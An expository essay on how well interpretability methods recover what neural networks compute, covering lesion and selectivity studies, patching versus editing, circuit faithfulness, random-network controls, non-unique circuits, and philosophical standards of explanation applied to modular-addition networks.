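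Brains also keep working when their circuits change considerably, which probably makes them harder to study. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) describes research in which the mechanisms behind this robustness caused Granger causality, one of the methods that gave false results on the chip, to fail.

The objection is stronger for lesions. The same chip runs Donkey Kong and Pitfall, and only the program in memory differs, so studying the transistors alone could not have shown what distinguishes the games. Brains and trained networks store much of what they have learned in their connections, so a lesion has a better chance of affecting one ability and sparing others. The chip experiment is therefore a good reason not to infer a part's function from what breaks without it, but it is weaker evidence that lesions are uninformative in networks.

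A second reply is that better hypotheses would have guided the analysis. Jonas and Kording largely agree. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. They could also have made the chip repeat a single sum, so that lesions would have affected one operation instead of a whole game. Vilas and colleagues make a similar case for networks. However, someone has to think of the right hypothesis first. Jonas and Kording point out that an enormous number of models of the brain are possible, and that much of the evidence for choosing between them comes from the methods being tested.

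### Are selective units the important ones?

An artificial neural network resembles a brain more than a chip does because it learns its task, and researchers can still observe and change every part of it. Lindsay (2022) therefore proposed, in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, trying neuroscience's methods on these networks before trusting them on brains. She and David Bau pursued the idea in a 2023 paper. The results of such tests would also help explainable AI researchers decide which methods to borrow.

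One assumption that both fields have often made is that units with a clear preference are the ones that matter. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in three image classifiers. They measured each unit's preference with an index adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) ÷ (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the unit's average activation for the class of image that activates it most, and m₂ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8. The researchers then switched off units one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed.

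In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was only 0.095. In a larger network that classified colour photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. A researcher who studied only the selective units, because they were easy to name, would have missed many of the important ones.

In later studies that removed many units together, however, selectivity seemed mildly beneficial, perhaps because selective units can stand in for one another when only one is missing. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that ablation can show whether a trained network uses its selective units, but not whether it needed to develop them. They therefore added a term to the training score that encouraged or discouraged selectivity.

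*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that follow-up work with this method found less selective networks more robust to natural distortions, and more selective networks more robust to deliberately altered images. The paper's own experiments indicate that selectivity matters early in training. Selective units may therefore help a network learn a task even if it can later perform it without them.

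### Finding a fact and changing it

Activation patching seemed to show where language models store facts such as the location of the Space Needle. If so, changing the weights it identifies should be the best way to change the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly.

For each fact, they used patching to measure how much of the right answer's probability each layer could restore. They then edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a chosen false answer. Each edit's score was the increase in the false answer's probability divided by the largest increase possible. For example, an edit that raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.90 would score 0.88 ÷ 0.98, or about 90 per cent.

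At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, the correlation between patching results and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the patching results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

Edits scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer tested except the last, so patching had little variation to predict, and the last layer probably explains much of the 94.7 per cent. But the researchers found the same lack of a relationship when they used other editing methods, models and measures of success.

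Hase and colleagues still regard patching as a reasonable way to find where a model carries information. A model may carry a fact through one layer and still give a different answer if an edit elsewhere overrides it. When they designed an editing task to resemble patching as closely as possible, the patching results predicted success to some extent. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the patching results, so patching failed as a guide to repairing a model.

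### Networks with known circuits

Neither of these studies could compare its results with a known mechanism, because the networks had learned their own. Other researchers build networks around a mechanism they have chosen. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes how this approach has developed. Tracr, from 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. If the program reverses a list, researchers know which part of the network carries out each step. InterpBench later provided more realistic networks that also contain known circuits.

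A circuit is the part of a network thought to produce a particular behaviour. To test one, researchers usually replace the signals from the rest of the network and compare the output with that of the intact network. The closer the two outputs are, the higher the circuit's *faithfulness*. Automated searches use this score to decide which circuits to keep, so better circuits need to receive higher scores.

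Geng, Zhang and colleagues (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, 2026) checked this with ten InterpBench networks and four behaviours of ordinary language models whose circuits researchers had already studied. They made many altered circuits of the same size by swapping some parts of each known circuit for other parts of the network. For each pair of circuits, they tested whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also matched the intact network's behaviour better on new prompts.

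When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the score ranked two altered circuits in the wrong order in 0.7 to 16.3 per cent of pairs, depending on the InterpBench network. For pairs that included the known circuit, the error rate was at most 9.3 per cent. The score was therefore usually a reasonable guide under these conditions.

The score was much less reliable when the researchers replaced signals with zeros instead of signals from other prompts. On a task where the language model had to complete a range of years with a later year, this change raised the score's error rate from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent. When the score favoured the wrong circuit in a pair, that circuit was on average about 26 percentage points less accurate than the other. Using average signals instead of zeros does not always reduce errors, and on a task about people's names it increased them.

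The problem also affects real searches. When comparing pairs of circuits that four automated methods had found in the language models, the score favoured the worse circuit in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, even when the replacement signals came from other prompts. Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to the replacement signals, which give the circuit inputs it would not normally receive. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of the 100 persistent errors they selected.

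Their standard for a better circuit is itself behavioural, and they also measured it with signals from other prompts. A circuit could meet that standard and still work differently from the intact network. The 2026 paper on language model agents notes that Tracr and InterpBench have mostly been used to test whether methods can find circuits. It also uses InterpBench to test explanations of the parts.

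### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 1,000 tests of pure noise will produce about 50 false positives.

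*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Images highlighted to explain such a network's output can still look sensible. In a random version of the language model BERT, a simple probe could partly predict whether film reviews were positive. The probe may have picked up real information, since a random network can pass on which words a review contains, but its success doesn't show that the network had identified the reviewer's opinion.

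Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used it to judge which words in new examples activated the feature. The score measured how accurate these judgements were.

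In many settings, the trained and random networks received similar scores. The gap was narrower in the larger models. In a further control, the trained network received random noise in place of each word, and its score fell almost to chance. A network therefore needed consistent input to score well above chance, but it did not need to have learned anything.

The random networks' features show how this happened. One responded to the word "trainers" and another to "small". Such features are easy to describe because the words are already in the text. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected of more abstract concepts. The random networks' features did not change in this way. Heap and colleagues show that a high average score does not establish that a sparse autoencoder has found something the network learned. They do not claim that sparse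 autoencoders find nothing of value in trained networks.

Researchers can guard against false findings with little extra work by running the same method on a randomised copy of the network and reporting how much better it does on the trained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that this removed some of the false findings from probes and made others much smaller. It also describes more specific comparisons, such as randomising one block of the network or using a copy from partway through training. These help separate what the network learned from what was already in its input or design.

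### Networks with too many answers

Even in a trained network, a method may find several explanations that pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for all such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had learned XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A system can get the same answers through different steps, by computing "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

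The network had two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Starting from algorithms also gave no single answer. The researchers tried two and found 159 perfect matches to the network's units under interchange interventions, with some for each algorithm.

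As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number, but only up to about four rules. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These tasks probably exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so there are few cases where rival explanations could differ, whereas a language model receives a huge variety of text. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show that it does.

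Some of the 85 circuits may also be real alternatives within the network. If two routes can each produce the answer, as when later layers make up for a missing layer, an account of either route is true but incomplete, and it would be a mistake to present it as the only mechanism. Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the system. This works for the inputs that researchers have tested, but explanations that give the same predictions for those inputs may give different predictions for new ones.

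### What a decisive test would require

The borrowed methods have passed some limited tests. On a microprocessor, Granger causality found some real connections, and reducing the activity to a few patterns revealed the clock signal. Faithfulness scores usually ranked known circuits correctly when the replacement signals came from other prompts. But lesions and tuning curves suggested false roles for the microprocessor's transistors, and patching was a poor guide to where to edit facts in a model. Average scores for sparse autoencoders often failed to distinguish trained networks from random ones. No method in these tests recovered a complete known algorithm without being given candidates.

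In a decisive test, one group would build networks that give the same answers by different algorithms, then pass them to other researchers without revealing which was which. Some networks would have two routes to the answer, and others random weights. The networks would need to be as large and as naturally trained as possible, because a method that works on a short compiled program may not work on a chatbot.

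The researchers would have to name the algorithm, locate its steps and predict what would happen under interventions they had not yet tried. They should also be free to answer that there was nothing to find. Across many networks, a method would have to do clearly better than guessing.

The test could also show how much hypotheses help. Half of the researchers would receive a list of possible algorithms, and the other half would work only from the network's parts. If only the researchers with the list succeeded, that would support Vilas and colleagues' view that theory should guide the search. If both groups did equally well, the case for Olah's preference for starting from the parts would be much stronger.

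Finally, the builders could damage one step in each network and ask the researchers to repair it without harming anything else. Jonas and Kording were inspired by an essay about whether a biologist could fix a radio. A repair would be harder to achieve by luck than a plausible description, and the carmaker whose vision network misses cyclists needs a repair.

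## What makes one explanation better than another?

Méloux and colleagues' XOR network contained 85 circuits that each did the whole task perfectly, so researchers need a reason besides perfect performance to prefer one explanation to another. Philosophers of science have proposed several standards, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on another. Small networks that learn clock arithmetic are useful for comparing these standards because researchers have published several competing accounts of how the networks work.

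### Saying what would happen under changes

The philosopher James Woodward holds that an explanation should show what would have happened if things had been different. It needs a general rule connecting a cause to an effect, and the rule must be roughly right about the actual case and about at least one case in which changing the cause changes the effect. If a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved her loan had she earned £30,000, she learns something mainly because she can guess a rule about income and lending. If she guesses wrong, the bank's statement is still true but doesn't explain much to her.

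Woodward considers an explanation deeper if its rule is more accurate and covers more cases. More abstract terms often help. In one of his examples, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since it also holds for crimson cards. But "because the card was something that makes the pigeon peck" is too abstract, because it doesn't identify what to change about the card.

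By this standard, a complete list of a network's inputs and outputs is a poor explanation, though perfectly accurate. A good rule may also cover more than one network. One image classifier recognised the tench, a freshwater fish, by the human fingers in the picture, because anglers usually hold the fish up for the camera. The rule that networks rely on whatever reliably accompanies a label in training explains this mistake and helps explain why Geirhos and colleagues' networks relied on texture.

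### Describing the real parts

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, thinks an explanation should go beyond a reliable rule and describe the mechanism: the system's parts, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. The explanation should describe how the system actually works, not just how it could work. Kästner and Crook apply this standard to AI when they recommend studying networks the way biologists study organisms.

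Craver's standard builds on Woodward's, because describing what a part does means describing what would change if someone altered it. Craver's standard doesn't require researchers to describe the smallest parts. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) gives the example of a computer program, which nobody needs to explain by describing how electrons move in the processor.

### False models that help people understand

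Surrogate models such as LIME fail Craver's test, since they don't work the same way as the network they imitate. Boris Babic and colleagues call such explanations "fool's gold", because they rationalise a decision without giving the real reasons for it. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that surrogates compute something different from the original and sometimes give different outputs, but denies that this prevents them from providing real understanding.

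According to Fleisher, the main purpose of an explanation is understanding. People understand why something happened if they accept an explanation that describes the relevant causal patterns and they can use that information. Understanding comes in degrees, and scientists often increase it with models they know are false.

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature as if its molecules took up no space and did not attract one another. According to the law, heating a sealed container from 300 to 330 kelvin should raise the pressure by 10 per cent, which is nearly right for many gases. The false assumptions make the calculation easy and show that attraction between molecules hardly matters under these conditions. Biologists similarly use a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually to explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry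 neighbours. These assumptions remove complications that would hide the long-term benefit of returning favours.

Fleisher thinks LIME simplifies in the same way. Its inventors used it to show that a classifier was distinguishing wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The classifier did not use LIME's linear formula, but anyone who saw the result could tell that the classifier would mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf.

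This is a good reply to the claim that surrogates can never explain anything, but people trust the gas law because physicists have tested it and know where it fails. Someone who receives a LIME explanation often has no such information. Fleisher acknowledges that different methods often disagree about which features mattered. He also says a bank owes a rejected applicant the true reason for its decision, so a surrogate that gets the reason wrong is not good enough, however simple it is.

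### Letting the purpose decide

Pluralists think that no single standard suits every explanation. Yao distinguishes four kinds, according to what people want to do with them:

- *diagnostic* explanations expose a system's inner workings, for instance so that a developer can repair it;
- *explication* explanations make an output understandable to the person who receives it;
- *expectation* explanations give stable generalisations about how the system behaves;
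- *role* explanations justify using the system in a particular social setting.

Yao would judge each kind of explanation by whether it helps people make the changes they want. This fits Zednik's view that different users need different knowledge, but a false explanation isn't acceptable just because it is useful. Yao separates the question of whether an explanation is accurate from whether it produces understanding, and an explanation can do either without the other.

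Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi proposed another kind of pluralism for mechanistic interpretability in 2025. They drew on several philosophical traditions to list explanatory virtues, including accuracy, simplicity and the ability to unify separate findings. Another virtue is being *hard to vary*, which means that changing a detail would spoil the explanation. Sutter and colleagues' most flexible alignment maps lacked this virtue because they could make almost any algorithm fit a network. But virtues can conflict, and people with different purposes may reasonably weigh them differently.

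### How a network might add on a clock

On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 9 is 5. Researchers train networks to do the same kind of addition on clocks with a different number of hours, often a prime number such as 59.

In Nanda and colleagues' account, the network turns each number into an angle. On a 12-hour dial, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 9 is at 270°. These add up to 510°, which is a full turn plus 150°, the position of 5. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from that position. The right answer scores 1, but 4 and 6 are only 30° away and score 0.87.

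The network widens this narrow lead by using several *frequencies*, which are like dials with different spacing. If each hour takes up 150° on a second dial, 4 and 6 score −0.87 on it. The two dials' scores then add up to 2 for the right answer, 0 for 4 and 6, and at most 1 for any other number. Nanda's team found between three and eight frequencies and checked this account with ablation.

Adding angles in this way requires the network to multiply, which is awkward for units that mostly add. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, describes an easier method, in which the network finds the point halfway along the straight line between the two numbers' positions on the dial. For 2 and 3, this midpoint lies at 75° from the centre, and for 8 and 9 it lies in the opposite direction, at 255°. The midpoints of all the pairs that make 5 lie on this same line through the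 centre. The network therefore only needs to identify the line, not which side of the centre the midpoint is on, and this takes an absolute value instead of a multiplication.

Zhong and colleagues named Nanda's method the *clock* and theirs the *pizza*, because the midpoints lie inside the circle, like toppings. In a pizza network, the score for an answer c at frequency k on an n-hour dial is

|cos(πk(a − b)/n)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

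The second part is the clock's score. The first part shrinks as the midpoint gets closer to the centre. With k = 1 on a 12-hour dial, the right answer scores 0.97 for 2 + 3 but only 0.26 for 0 + 5, while in a clock network it would score 1 for both sums. Zhong's team used this difference to classify networks. They found clocks in networks that learned how much attention to give each number, and pizzas in networks whose attention was fixed to be equal for both numbers.

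### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of one more general algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about identifying a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 11 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and 1 when divided by 4. The first remainder narrows the number to 2, 5, 8 or 11, and the second to 1, 5 or 9, so it must be 5.

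A prime number such as 59 has no smaller factors to provide exact clues like these, but a network can use approximate ones. On the 12-hour dial with 30° spacing, a unit that responds most to 5 also responds strongly to 4 and 6. With 150° spacing, it also responds strongly to 0 and 10. Only 5 gets a strong response in both cases.

McCracken and colleagues proved that, if the network's output is a sum of such waves, the number of frequencies needed to clearly separate the right answer from the others grows only with the logarithm of the dial's size. Their formula implies that for a 59-hour dial, five random frequencies have at least a 90 per cent chance of putting the right answer ahead of every other by a tenth of the maximum score. For a dial 100 times as large, nine are enough. The number of frequencies in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve across many dial sizes. In networks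 without attention layers, replacing units with the fitted waves left accuracy at 100 per cent.

This is good evidence that quite different networks share a structure, but weaker evidence for the comparison with remainders, because the proof depends only on the waves, which the clock and pizza accounts also include.

McCracken and colleagues accepted that networks might compute these waves in different ways. Later that year, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the clock does not arise in practice. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's team had published, and examined all the units of one frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to these units formed the same disc of midpoints, which accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. They also trained hundreds of new networks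 and found that units in the supposed clocks responded most when the two numbers were close together, as in a pizza.

Networks that received the two numbers side by side, instead of adding their representations together, formed a third arrangement. They kept the two positions separate in a torus, a shape like the surface of a doughnut. Their output, like a clock's, hardly depended on how far apart the numbers were, so such output isn't enough to show that a network contains a clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports networks that score from 0.976 to 0.990 on Zhong's measure of how little this distance matters, compared with 0.85 for Zhong's clock and 0.17 for the pizza. These scores are evidence against a pizza, but they don't distinguish a clock from a torus.

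### Judging the accounts

The table compares the three accounts with a simple statement that the network adds the numbers and wraps round.

| Account | Woodward: what changes does it cover? | Craver: does it give the real parts? | Does it help people understand? | Purpose it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds and wraps round | Any change to the inputs, none inside the network | No | Yes, at once | Using the network |
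| Clock | Changes to the inputs and frequencies | In detail, but perhaps wrongly | Yes, with some trigonometry | Teaching how angles can do addition |
| Pizza | The same, and the effect of distance between the numbers | In detail, with better support in networks with attention | Yes, but it is harder to picture | Altering one of these networks |
| Approximate remainders | Many designs and dial sizes, in less detail | Groups of units, but not how they compute the waves | The idea is simple, the mathematics less so | Predicting what new networks will learn |

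The standards differ most on the simple statement. It is almost perfect for someone who only wants to predict answers, but by Craver's standard it only describes what needs explaining. Woodward's preference for breadth favours approximate remainders, as does Ayonrinde and Jaburi's interest in unification. An engineer who wanted to repair one network would learn more from a correct account of its parts.

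The clock is a difficult case for Fleisher's view. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, it still helps people learn why angles produce the right answer. But the idealisations Fleisher defends are deliberate, and Nanda's team offered the clock as a description of what the network does. It could become a useful idealisation once people know where it fails. For instance, it wrongly implies that the network answers 2 + 3 and 0 + 5 with equal confidence.

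Breadth also depends on which cases one counts. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) extends the clock to multiplication, which becomes addition of exponents when each number is written as a power of the same base. On a seven-hour dial, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5 after removing multiples of 7. None of the accounts transfers as neatly to Llama, which uses ordinary addition even for months. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Llama would find the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Llama does use waves to find the sum, so part of the small networks' method carries over.

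### Which disagreements an experiment could settle

Whether one general account is better than several detailed ones depends largely on what the explanation is for. Researchers could agree on every fact about these networks and still choose differently, because one wants to repair a network and another wants to predict what the next one will learn. They can resolve the disagreement by stating their purposes.

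Whether trained networks contain clocks is a factual dispute, and the best way to settle it is to test which account correctly predicts the effects of interventions that nobody has tried yet. Two changes to the activations just after the attention layer would distinguish the accounts, at least in their idealised forms. Researchers could run 2 + 3 and insert the activations from 0 + 5, which has the same answer. In a separate run on the same sum, they could reverse the sign of every activation that carries the frequency.

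| What the activations contain | After inserting 0 + 5 | After reversing the signs |
|---|---|---|
| Clock: the angle of the sum | No change | The answer moves half a turn, from 5 to 11 |
| Pizza: the midpoint | The score for 5 falls from 0.97 to 0.26 | The answer is still 5 |
| Torus: both positions separately | Little change | The answer is still 5 |

Reversing the signs doesn't affect the pizza's answer because the midpoint stays on the same line. In the torus, each number moves half a turn, for a full turn in total. The networks with learned attention should behave like clocks if Zhong's classification is right, and like pizzas if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right. Real networks use several frequencies at once, so researchers would have to change all of them together and calculate the expected scores in advance.

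Researchers should also make random changes of the same size for comparison. *Grokking Can Be Steered* uses a similar control to test which frequencies matter, removing randomly chosen frequencies as well as the strongest ones.

All three accounts use waves, so testing the approximate-remainder account requires predictions about new designs. When a network has one hidden layer and receives each number as a separate on-off signal, it learns nearly all the possible frequencies, of which a 59-hour dial has 29. If engineers add another layer, or let the network learn its own representation of the numbers, it usually learns only a handful. McCracken and colleagues discovered how to cause this change but do not know why it happens. Their account would be deeper by Woodward's standard if someone extended it to predict correctly how many frequencies an untried design would learn.
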